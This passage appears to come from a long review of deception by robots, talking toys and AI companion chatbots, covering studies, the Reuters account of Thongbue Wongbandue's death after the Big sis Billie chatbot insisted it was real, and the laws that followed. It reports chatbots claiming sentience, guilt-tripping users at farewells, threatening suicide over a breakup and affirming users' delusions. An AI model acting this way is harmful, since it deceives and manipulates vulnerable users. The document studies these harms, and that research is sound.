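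Young children behave differently with a machine that responds by itself. Peter Kahn and colleagues (2006) gave 80 children, aged from almost three to six, time with both a stuffed dog and Aibo, the robot dog. The children answered questions about the two dogs similarly, but they more often made the stuffed dog move as though it were alive, and they treated it more roughly. With Aibo, they more often seemed wary or tried to get it to respond. This suggests that they were making up the stuffed dog's behavior themselves but waiting to see what Aibo would do. The study also suggests that researchers can miss such differences if they only ask children questions and don't watch them.

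Toys that use language models go further because they also supply the words. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested several for its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. A teddy bear called Kumma told the testers where to find knives and matches, and discussed sex in detail. Its maker, FoloToy, suspended sales after the report came out. Some toys also acted dismayed when the testers said they had to leave.

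The dismay matters more for the comparison with a soft toy. A child can decide that her teddy is sad to see her go, and then decide that it has cheered up. If a talking toy says it is sad, she may feel she has to stay. Someone at a company chose the toy's manner or failed to check it. The testers were adults, so the report shows what the toys will say but not what a child would believe. Even so, the remark about soft toys does little to justify toys like these, because it depends on the child controlling the pretence.

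### A robot teacher that told lies

A robot can mislead older children even when they fully understand what it is. Salem and Sumi (2024), in *Deception detection in educational AI*, used Furhat, a robotic head with a face projected from behind, to teach 22 Japanese pupils aged 14 and 15. Half the pupils saw a human-looking face and half saw an anime face. The researchers were concerned about the false statements that generative AI produces, but they wrote the lessons themselves and recorded a man reading them.

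Eight of the ten short lessons were deceptive. In one, the robot said that Suriname was a cold country whose people ate penguins for dinner. In another, it said that a gene common among people from Nagoya prevents allergies to sugarcane juice. In the two honest lessons, it gave facts about Monaco and encouraged the pupils to do their best. After each lesson, the pupils answered questions on its content and said whether the robot had told the truth and whether they believed it completely.

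Most pupils thought the robot was telling the truth, and all of them were surprised when the researchers revealed the deception at the end. Pupils taught by the human-looking face were more likely to say they believed the robot completely. This result is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers pooled several answers from each pupil and there were only 11 pupils in each group. Pupils taught by the anime face scored slightly higher on the lessons' content, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

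The experiment did not compare the robot with a human teacher or a textbook, so it cannot show that the robot made the lies more believable. Pupils have good reason to trust a lesson given at school with their teachers' approval. Still, the result suggests that recognising a character as a depiction is not enough protection against deception, because many of the pupils believed what the robot told them about the world even though its anime face on a plastic head was plainly a depiction.

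### Who can consent

When people with dementia cannot decide for themselves, someone else usually decides for them. All three groups in the Swiss interviews accepted that relatives or the care team could do this, after explaining the technology to the person. The clinicians and researchers interviewed in 2019 thought proxies should follow what the person would have wanted, and most of them favoured asking people while they can still decide. They also thought the person's current reactions should count. One argued that if a patient says "I don't like this robot", staff must respect that.

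*Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* (Palmier, Rigaud and colleagues, 2024), a review of 25 publications on robotic coaches for older people, recommends advance directives and proxies. It also says staff should ask for consent again regularly and remind users what the technology is. A trial described in *Doll therapy in residential dementia care in China* will require written consent from residents' legal representatives and seek the residents' own agreement whenever appropriate.

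Parents normally give consent for young children. Salem and Sumi obtained consent from the pupils and the school but did not ask the parents, because they considered the experiment safe. The pupils had agreed to lessons with a robot, but the researchers could hardly have asked them to agree to the lies without spoiling the experiment.

Proxy consent can make it legitimate to use an agent, but it does not change a user's belief that the character is real into pretence. If a daughter agrees to a storytelling agent for her father, her knowledge that the character is fictional does not help him understand this. She may also benefit from the arrangement, for example by getting an afternoon's rest, which is a good reason for someone else to check how he is responding.

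### Checking whether pretence has become belief

AMPER's designers point out that users may shift between make-believe and belief as they use the app for longer, so asking them only on the first day would not be enough. The research suggests several signs designers could look for, although nobody has yet shown how reliable they are.

The most useful signs of deception are probably things people do after the conversation ends. A resident who sets aside part of her lunch for the character is acting on a false belief about it, as was the cognitively impaired American man who set off to meet "Big sis Billie", a text chatbot. Carers are well placed to notice such behaviour, and the AMPER trial plan already includes weekly feedback from them. That feedback could also cover whether the person has mentioned the character between sessions or worried about it.

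Concrete questions are also worth asking. Elisabeth herself asked "Is it alive?", and a carer could gently ask her the same question. A designer could ask a four-year-old whether the talking bear gets hungry in the cupboard, then ask the same about an ordinary teddy. A child who says yes to both may just be playing, but one who says yes only for the talking bear and wants to leave it some food probably believes it.

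If a user believes in the character, the designer doesn't necessarily have to take it away, since doing so could distress the user. The designer should first remove any line that gives the user a reason to look after the character, such as one saying that it is hungry, lonely or sad to see them go.

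## Companion products that claim to be real

A care home loses nothing by cutting an agent's line about being lonely. Companies that sell companion products (agents marketed mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support) have less reason to cut it, because they tend to earn more from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising when customers keep talking.

### How the products present a character

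Customers can often choose a companion's looks, voice and background. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes several products that offer much more than a chat window. Replika can use augmented reality to show its character standing in the user's room. Kindroid's animated characters wave, and their mouths move as they talk. Nomi sends realistic photographs of what looks like an ordinary person.

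Other features suggest that the character has a memory and a life of its own. Once a conversation on Nika AI passes fifty exchanges, the software writes a journal entry in the character's voice about how it felt. Companions bring up small details that users mentioned days earlier, and they can message users first. While one woman was visiting her human boyfriend, her Character.AI companion sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with someone else.

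Some companies charge for affection. Replika has offered friendship for free but charged for romance. A woman who used the app BIMOBIMO said that her AI boyfriend would angrily block her when they argued. She used up her free messages trying to win him back, and then had to pay for more. The company stood to profit from these quarrels, though it may not have planned them.

### What companions told sixteen young adults

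Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Ten of the relationships were continuing and six had ended. Six participants had used general chatbots such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek rather than companion products, and much of the interaction participants described was in text.

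Many users said their companions had insisted on being real. One companion told a DeepSeek user, "I wanted to tell you that I truly existed." The BIMOBIMO user asked her companion whether he would find her if he came into the real world. He said he would find her right away, and she concluded that "he probably really did love me". Her question shows she knew he was not a man living somewhere else, but she seems to have believed in his feelings. A ChatGPT user said he and his companion both knew she was virtual. He still felt she existed, and he was deeply moved when she said she wished she could cook for him.

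Companions also invented experiences. A woman travelling alone sent her companion a photograph of where she was, and he recommended a Hunan restaurant nearby. When she found it and asked how he knew about it, he said he had eaten there on a business trip with colleagues. She knew he had made up the trip, but she no longer felt lonely. An autistic participant's companion said his own family had hated him for being autistic. The participant found this helpful and thought the product was worth its $40 price. Like the older adults who enjoyed the exercise counsellor's stories, these users did not seem to mind an invented past. But the autistic participant's companion had a past that closely resembled the participant's own, which gave the participant a better reason to keep paying.

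Some of the companions' behaviour made them harder to leave. A Replika user who had decided to delete the app after an exam said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". When she logged in again years later for the study, the character told her it had missed her. The autistic participant wanted to give up Kindroid but went back, and he blamed the characters' waving hands and moving faces. His account is one of the few pieces of evidence that an animated body itself can make a companion harder to leave.

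The worst case involved a Character.AI companion that another user had based on a mentally ill character from a book. A woman who had not read the book began a relationship with him. When she tried to break up, he said he would kill himself if she left. This frightened her, although she knew that he was "not a real person". If she had read the book, she might have recognised the threat as part of the story, but it would still have been upsetting.

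Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build relationships. They conclude that companies design companions to hold on to users. Their interviews and chat excerpts show what the companions said, but not why. Language models are trained on many stories about jealous lovers, so a companion could act like one without anybody at the company asking for it.

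### Farewells that keep people talking

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. The apps replied with one of six manipulative tactics in 37 per cent of 1,200 text conversations. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), and others tried to make the user curious, for example by offering to show a selfie.

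That figure comes from the apps' replies to a simulated user after a short chat. In three collections of real conversations, only 11.5 to 23.2 per cent included a farewell. The share was over half in some of the longest conversations, so the most involved users probably encounter these tactics most often.

The researchers then ran experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased people's chat activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. The baseline was probably low, because someone who gets a plain goodbye has little reason to reply. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

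Curiosity and anger do not require a false belief. A user who knows that a character has no face to photograph can still want to see the selfie, and an angry user can write back only to complain. People therefore often object to these farewells as manipulative rather than deceptive.

### Claims of sentience in harmful conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which deception is more clearly at issue. It analyses 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm. Many of them came from a support group. The chats were with text chatbots, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general assistant rather than a companion product. A language model sorted the messages into 28 categories, and its labels matched the researchers' majority judgement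 in 77.9 per cent of those they checked.

In 21.2 per cent of its messages, and in all but one of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings or was sentient. These messages include lines that a character in a romance might say, such as "I believe in you, with every ounce of my soul", and claims about the software, such as "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." A user who was only pretending to have a girlfriend could still believe the claim about the software.

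At least 15 of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. After a user did so, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages, and 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest itself. A lonely user who hopes the chatbot has feelings is therefore especially likely to be told that it does, and may take this as confirmation.

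Conversations also went on more than 50 per cent longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient, and more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. This does not show that the claims kept people talking, because someone already absorbed in a conversation may both invite such claims and stay longer.

Some of these users acted on their beliefs. One came to believe that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. This person died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

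### Thongbue Wongbandue and "Big sis Billie"

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) is a Reuters report about Thongbue Wongbandue, known as Bue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey. It is based on his family's account and the chat transcript. Bue had never fully regained his mental focus after a stroke in 2017, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away.

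Meta launched Billie, a "ride-or-die older sister" character, with the celebrity Kendall Jenner in 2023. It withdrew that version within a year but left a variant, Big sis Billie, on Facebook Messenger. The character had a profile picture of a young woman and chatted by text.

Bue's first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typing mistake. The character flirted with him in reply. He told it that he had had a stroke and was confused. When it claimed to have feelings "beyond just sisterly love", he suggested meeting first. It offered to visit him that weekend, and he proposed visiting it instead. He asked several times whether it was real, and it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him an address in New York and a door code.

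A notice at the top of the chat with Billie read, "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate," but Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type under the character's name, but its picture had a blue check mark beside it, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. Meta's internal rules did not restrict its chatbots from claiming to be real people or from suggesting meetings with users.

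On 25 March, Bue's wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going to New York, and his wife hid his phone. His son called the police, who said they could not stop him. He left that evening with a suitcase and fell near a university car park while hurrying through the dark to catch a train. He died three days later. The death certificate lists the cause as blunt force injuries of the neck.

The transcript leaves little doubt about why he set out, but it doesn't show why he fell, and he might have fallen on some other errand. His daughter thinks he would probably have stopped believing that a woman was waiting for him if the chatbot had not said it was real. That is plausible, since he kept asking whether it was real, but it is not certain. Meta declined to comment on his death.

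When Bue asked whether Billie was real, he could get an answer only from the character, which kept up the fiction. The audience of an acceptable fiction should know that it is fiction, but Bue had never asked for romantic role-play and so did not know. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie was still suggesting dates and that Meta's characters were still claiming to be real.

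### Benefits, and how common harm is

Bue's widow told Horwitz that she could see a case for companions that help people of her age out of depression, though she objected to the romance. Some research supports her. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that companions reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In one of those earlier studies, 314 people talked to a text companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Moore and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with a waiting list.

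A week of relief could still lead to longer-term harm. Chen and Hiniker cite a 2026 randomised trial which found that, for some groups, investing in an AI relationship took time and energy away from relationships with people. However, the benefits may not depend on deception, since the traveller who felt less lonely knew that her companion had never been to the restaurant.

None of this research shows how common serious harm is. Moore and colleagues selected their 19 users for having suffered harm, and had no comparison group. Chatbots may claim to be sentient just as often to users who are not harmed. Chen and Hiniker's 16 volunteers chose which chats to share, and some had already posted about their relationships online. The farewell study counted manipulative replies but did not measure how many people they harmed.

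Enough people use AI companions that even a rare harm could affect many of them. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 16 per cent of American adults said they had used AI for companionship, and Replika reported more than 40 million users in 2025. The companies have conversation records that could help establish how often harm occurs. Moore and colleagues want them to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers.

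### Who answers for the harm

Clark and Fischer would look to the authorities behind the character. Meta itself created Big sis Billie, so that character's authority is easy to identify. The companion that threatened suicide had at least two authorities, the user who created him and the company whose software produced the threat.

Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, compare what such companies owe their users with what novelists and game developers owe their readers and players. Their title refers to Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), a novel whose hero kills himself. After it came out, suicides among young men reportedly rose, and researchers later named this kind of contagion the Werther effect. The story could affect readers without their believing Werther was real. Voinea and colleagues think the same is true of chatbots, and quote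 users who say they are pretending. One, who had set up ChatGPT as her boyfriend, said, "I don't actually believe he's real".

In their view, makers are morally responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to prevent it. Novels, games and chatbots differ in how foreseeable and how preventable their harms are.

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
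| What the maker can change after release | Very little, short of a revised edition | Rules and content, through updates | The character's personality and the limits on what it says |
| What the maker can learn about users | Little about how each reader responds | Patterns of play | What individual users say, as they say it |
| How the story responds | It is the same for everyone | It varies within limits set by the developer | It adapts to each user and can cover any topic |
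| When it stops | At the end of a chapter or the book | Often at the end of a level or mission | Whenever the user chooses to stop |

A chatbot company has less control than a novelist over each sentence, but much more over what happens next. Goethe could not know that a particular reader was in despair, or change the next page for him. Voinea and colleagues also argue that companies create "leaky" fiction through interfaces that look like ordinary messaging apps and characters that say they missed the user. They think a company may have to withdraw its product if grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts to prevent them.

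The argument applies well to Billie. Meta could have foreseen that some confused person would believe a character that said it was real and gave an address, even though it could not have predicted what would happen to Bue. A rule against such claims would have required no monitoring. The argument is harder to defend when it relies on companies watching conversations, because users tell companions things in confidence, and a company that secretly reads those conversations commits what Danaher calls betrayal. Automatic checks for suicidal messages would be easier to defend if the company told users about them.

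Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, doubt that most people in such cases are playing along. In most of the text-chatbot cases they studied, users did not experience the conversation as role-play, unlike readers of novels, who generally remain aware that the characters are fictional. ChatGPT convinced one user, a Canadian recruiter, that he had discovered a new mathematical framework. Improvising actors accept each other's ideas but also introduce resistance, whereas the chatbots mostly just agreed.

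Roine and colleagues studied extreme cases, and Voinea and colleagues quote people who say they are pretending, so neither shows what is typical. But the case for holding companies responsible does not depend on who is right. If many users do not realise they are dealing with fiction, harm is easier to foresee and companies have more reason to prevent it.

### The lawsuits

Moral responsibility does not determine legal liability, and the best-known case ended without a trial. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that long, intimate conversations with the company's chatbots, one of which played a character from *Game of Thrones*, led to his suicide. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the parties have settled and that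 the case prompted a wave of other lawsuits.

Several of the later suits concern general text chatbots. In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. Another suit against OpenAI concerns the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine. By April 2026 Google faced a suit alleging that its Gemini chatbot had instigated a planned "mass casualty attack".

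Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company mainly blamed high development costs, but also cited legal and regulatory difficulties. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set an auction for 1 December and court hearings on the sale for 3 and 4 December. The company asked to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as the law allows. A buyer could then acquire the technology without responsibility for past harm, and families with unsettled claims might have to seek compensation from what remains of the company or from other defendants such as Google.

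## Whether telling users the truth is enough

Most notices telling users that they are talking to software correct only one belief. Someone who reads that a character is a machine may still think that it has feelings, and may have no idea who operates it or what the operator wants from the conversation. So if deception means causing a false belief, a company that gives an accurate notice may still be deceiving its users.

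Many users already know what the notice tells them. For Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, researchers spoke to people who use text chatbots for emotional support and found that they generally knew they were not talking to a human. Others may read the notice and not believe it. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025), a review of 101 articles on software that acts as a therapist, reports a worry that some patients will go on believing there is a person, or a malevolent force, behind a chatbot even after learning that it is a machine.

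### Believing that a computer is in control

The experiment by Gratch and colleagues with a virtual health interviewer shows what one piece of information can change. As well as varying whether software or a hidden person ran the interviewer, they varied which of these participants believed. Those told about a person heard that the interviewer was "like a puppet" for someone who could see and hear them. It began with easy questions, moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and finished by asking what people were proud of. Participants then filled in questionnaires, with these average scores:

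| Measure | Told it was a computer | Told it was a person | Really software | Really a hidden person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being judged | 16.5 | 18.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Effort to make a good impression | 56.3 | 59.8 | 58.4 | 57.7 |
| Ease of using the system | 72.5 | 68.5 | 67.2 | 73.9 |

Belief had a statistically significant effect on the first two measures, though only barely on the second. The software probably scored lower for ease of use because it made more mistakes than the hidden operators. One participant who had expected an audience complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

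These scores measure how guarded people felt, not what they revealed. In a journal article on the experiment, Gale Lucas and colleagues also reported that observers rated people who believed a computer controlled the character as more willing to disclose, and that those people showed sadness more intensely. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reported that they disclosed "more honestly and openly". "Openly" is fair, but nobody checked the answers against medical records, so the experiment can't show that they were more honest.

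Gratch and colleagues excluded 85 of the 239 people they recruited from their analysis, mostly for answering incorrectly when asked whether a computer or a human had been in control. So roughly a quarter of the people recruited did not believe, or had not taken in, what the experimenters told them. Excluding them makes sense in a study of the effects of belief, but a company that relies on a notice still has to deal with customers who don't believe it.

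Appel, von der Pütten and colleagues (2012), in *Does Humanity Matter?*, found much less. They asked 90 people in Los Angeles three questions, the last about the biggest disappointment in their life. Half thought the questions came from a computer and half from another participant next door. Participants either read the questions as text or heard them in the recorded voice of an animated woman, who nodded and shifted her posture as people answered aloud. This two-by-two design varied who participants believed was in control and how many human-like cues they were given.

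Participants' belief about whether they were talking to a person affected only one of 20 measures, a questionnaire about whether they felt they were in someone's presence. Those who thought they were talking to a person averaged 4.2 out of 7, against 3.2 for the others. Even that result is doubtful, because the questionnaire asked whether "the person" seemed conscious and alive, and participants who had been told they were talking to a person were more likely to agree. The animated woman affected three measures. People paid her more attention, rated her less negatively and felt more strongly that they and she were aware of each other.

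Neither factor changed how much people said, how many of their good qualities they listed or how intimate their answers about disappointment were. This is evidence against the idea that people tell a machine more, and better evidence than a questionnaire about fear. But with about 45 people on each side of a comparison, the researchers could easily have missed an effect as modest as the one Gratch and colleagues found. Participants in this study also imagined that a fellow volunteer was listening, and a volunteer may have seemed less intimidating than a researcher asking about symptoms.

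### Why people confide in machines, and who receives what they say

People may tell a computer things they would keep from a doctor because they expect a person to judge them. That can be a sound reason, since software has no opinion of them. Gratch and colleagues cite an earlier review by Weisband and Kiesler, who thought that computers also give people the impression that their answers "disappear" into the machine, but that impression is usually mistaken.

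A true notice can give users a false sense of privacy. Someone who learns that an interviewer is "only a computer" may relax because nobody is listening at that moment, and forget that somebody could read the transcript later.

Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, compared three ways of asking American soldiers returning from deployment about symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The first was the official form these soldiers fill in, which includes three questions about such symptoms. Their answers go into their military records, and many fear they could lose a posting or a security clearance by answering "yes". The second was an anonymous version of the form, and the third was an interview by a virtual human, with a promise that the recordings would not be released outside the research team. The 24 National Guard members in the analysis reported an average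 of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymous one and 0.79 to the virtual human.

The soldiers also told the virtual human more than they wrote on the anonymous form, which Lucas and colleagues attribute to rapport. The format could also explain this, since the form asked for a yes or no while the virtual human invited people to talk. So could the order, since participants always completed the anonymous form first. In a second study of 126 service members and veterans, with the same wording in both formats, the averages were 1.21 and 1.05, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clear only among people with milder symptoms.

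If the army used the same virtual human for its official screening, the character would be just as artificial and encouraging, but it would be collecting evidence for the soldiers' employer. Telling soldiers that it was a machine would not warn them of this. They would need to know who would receive their answers, ideally before the character put them at ease.

Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues note that health confidentiality laws cover doctors and hospitals but not chatbots, which leaves companies freer to sell what users tell the chatbots. In *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026), the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo said that companions lack the legal confidentiality protections that therapists have. A companion that replies "You can tell me anything" does not disclose that these protections are missing.

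### Hidden operators

Sometimes users make the opposite mistake and think software is responding when a person is. Researchers cause this mistake deliberately with the Wizard of Oz method, which lets them test a character before the software to run it exists. In the first version of the health interviewer, operators in another room chose its remarks from a fixed library and decided when it should speak, nod or ask a follow-up question. The team then used the operators' choices to train the automated version.

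Researchers lie to participants when they say that a computer is in control but a person is. In the study by Appel and colleagues, half of the participants described their biggest disappointment to what they thought was an artificial intelligence, while an experimenter in the next room triggered each question. The researchers told them the truth afterwards.

At a Tesla event near Los Angeles in October 2024, Optimus humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests. Elon Musk had told the crowd that the robots would walk among them, but Tesla did not make clear from the stage that people were helping to run them. Bloomberg reported a few days later that staff had controlled some of the robots' abilities remotely. When one guest asked, an operator speaking through a robot said that a human was assisting.

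A visitor who believed that software was producing the conversation would have greatly overestimated what Tesla had built. A sign reading "You are talking to a machine" would have reinforced that mistake. In a home, a hidden operator would also mean that a stranger could look around the living room. The robotics company 1X has been more open about remote operation. When it began taking orders for its household humanoid Neo in October 2025, it told buyers that its staff could remotely guide the robot through chores it did not know, at times the owner had agreed to.

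### What a label does to a friendship

For a companion product, it matters whether knowing the truth weakens the user's bond with the character. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, with 492 participants and using text only. Participants exchanged increasingly personal questions and answers with a partner, a procedure psychologists use to make strangers feel close quickly. Either people or a language model had prepared the partner's answers in advance.

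When everyone thought their partner was human, those who talked to the AI about emotional subjects felt closer to it than others did to real people. The AI had disclosed more about "itself", and participants disclosed more in return. The researchers then told some people that their partner was an AI. *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* (Dolan, 2026), a report on the study, states that people given this label felt less close to their partner, whether a human or the AI had written the answers, and wrote shorter replies. But they still felt closer at the end of the conversation than at the beginning.

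So the label had an effect, but it did not prevent a bond from forming. In the health interviews, by contrast, believing they were talking to a computer made people less guarded, probably because the two groups wanted different things. A patient with an embarrassing symptom may be relieved that nobody is there, whereas someone trying to make a friend has less reason to make an effort with a computer. The participants in this study were also students meeting a partner for the first time, so their reactions are weak evidence of how someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year would react.

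People who feel connected to a chatbot often know the truth about it already. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* uses the term "dual consciousness" for knowing that a chatbot can't care while feeling connected to it anyway. One user wrote that although their Replika was an AI and this was an app, "she does genuinely make me happy".

### Reminders that a companion is not human

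Some American states now require companies to repeat the notice during long conversations. In February 2026 the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and Campos-Castillo published an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* arguing that this could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their case:

- People in relationships with chatbots already know that they are not human, and this has not stopped them from becoming attached.
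- People confide in chatbots partly because they are not human and won't tease or judge them. Confiding strengthens attachment, so reminders could increase it.
- Users who get comfort from a chatbot are often sad that it isn't a person. Reminding someone isolated of this could make them feel more alone.
- In the most extreme cases, a user might think of suicide as a way of joining the character. One young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message.

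The second argument is hard to reconcile with the first. If users already know that a companion is a machine, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide in it. At most, the reminder makes the fact more vivid, and in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, the AI label made people write less.

The third argument is more convincing, because reminding people of something they already know can still hurt them. A lonely widower may know that his companion is software and not want to hear it every three hours. An interviewee called Kim told The State News (2026) that such a reminder would leave them miserable and lonelier, since they would still have nobody else to talk to. But this is one person's prediction, and the paper by Laestadius and Campos-Castillo reports no trial comparing users who received repeated reminders with users who didn't. Campos-Castillo also told Higley that there is no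 clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment.

The argument also concerns people who know they are talking to a chatbot. Thongbue Wongbandue, who set off to meet the chatbot Big sis Billie, kept asking whether it was real, and a notice that reappeared at the right moment might have helped him. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts, and want research into when companies should send or pause them. To time reminders this way, a company would have to monitor how upset each user was, and it would have a commercial reason to delay them.

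### Why informed people may still not be able to consent

*Knowledge Isn't Power*, written by computer scientists and legal scholars in Canada, applies the standard of informed consent to social robots. In medicine, patients must understand the information they are given, not just receive it. A patient who agrees to "tissue removal" may not realise that surgeons will take out an entire organ. Similarly, the buyer of a robot may read that it has several cameras without realising that it can still see when its eyes are closed.

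The article's more unusual claim is that people who do understand may still be unable to decide freely. In an experiment it describes, people did a tedious task after hearing that they could stop whenever they liked. Each time they tried to stop, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Some said they obeyed because a robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected, a reasonable belief that helped keep them working.

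This is a good example of people not being protected by what they know. However, it doesn't show that robots are especially hard to refuse, because people also obey human experimenters, as Milgram found in his studies of obedience. The article cites other research in which people complied more readily with a robot in the room than with a character on a screen.

*Knowledge Isn't Power* also holds that all social robots mislead users to some extent, because their appearance does not match their abilities. Clark and Fischer would reply that a visitor can see a face on a machine without drawing any false conclusion from it. The article's practical advice, which doesn't depend on who is right, is that designers should avoid mismatches in anything relevant to the decision to use the robot. A cheerful voice might be acceptable on a robot that carries laundry, but a dummy eye that distracts from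 the real camera would not be.

The article draws a useful comparison with the law on bars. Bars profit from selling alcohol, which weakens their customers' judgement, so courts expect them to take steps to keep drinkers safe rather than leaving that to the drinkers. The article proposes a similar responsibility for companies that use a robot's social behaviour to lower people's guard. This seems better than a longer consent form, because it would protect users who never understood the form and those who understood it but gave in anyway.

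### What the rules require

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are interacting with AI. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, including some duties to mark AI-generated content, but not this disclosure requirement.

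New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), and also requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. It requires a notice wherever a reasonable user could mistake the chatbot for a human, according to Mondaq's *State Companion Bot Laws*. China's internet regulator published draft measures on humanlike AI services in December 2025, and these are the broadest of the three.

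| Rule | What users must be told | When | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That they are interacting with AI, and that a system is reading their emotions from their face or voice | By the first interaction, unless the use of AI is obvious | Claims to have feelings, hidden human operators and the purpose of the conversation |
| New York, General Business Law Article 47 | That the companion is not human and cannot feel human emotion | At the start, and at least every three hours | What the character says between notices, who reads the conversation and why |
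| California, SB 243 | That the chatbot is artificial | Where a reasonable person could be misled; for known minors in any case, with a reminder every three hours | Adults who know it is software but believe in its affection, and the company's purposes |
| China, draft of December 2025 | That they are interacting with AI | On first use, on logging in again and when they seem dependent, with a prompt to take a break after two hours | Hidden human operators, and affectionate claims that do not manipulate users into bad decisions |

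The EU rule makes an exception for obvious cases. People can see that a plastic robot is a machine, so its maker may never have to tell them, even if the owner thinks the robot is fond of her. Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users* similarly argues that a statement such as "I am not human" does not remove the emotional risks of companions.

Of the rules in the table already in force, only New York's requires companies to correct a belief about the character's feelings. But it does not stop the character from contradicting the correction. A user could read that her companion cannot feel human emotion and, a minute later, hear it say it cried while she was away. She then has to decide which to believe, and she may trust the character more because she talks to it every day.

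None of these provisions makes a company explain why a character says what it does. European data protection law requires companies to identify themselves and state what they will use personal data for, but they usually do so in a privacy notice that users see once, if at all. The man in Kaczmarek's example could receive every notice in the table and still not know that his chatbot girlfriend's displays of emotion are meant to sell him a premium version. A user could also receive them all without learning that a robot was recording when it seemed to be switched off, which is the hidden state deception that worries Danaher most. Other laws on privacy or unfair trading might cover such cases, but only if somebody discovered them.

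The notices also address only the danger that users will mistake a machine for a person. A rule about disclosing AI doesn't help someone who confides in a robot because she thinks only software can hear her, though she may most need to know about its human operator.

Legislators can restrict what a character claims as well as require a notice. Since February 2025, the EU Act has banned purposefully deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. China's draft would forbid services that imitate an older user's relatives, which would rule out a robot that calms a confused mother in her daughter's voice. Since 1 July 2026, according to Orrick, Tennessee has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. A similar ban on claiming to be a real person would have covered Billie's "I'm REAL", whether or not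 Bue had read the notice at the top of the chat.
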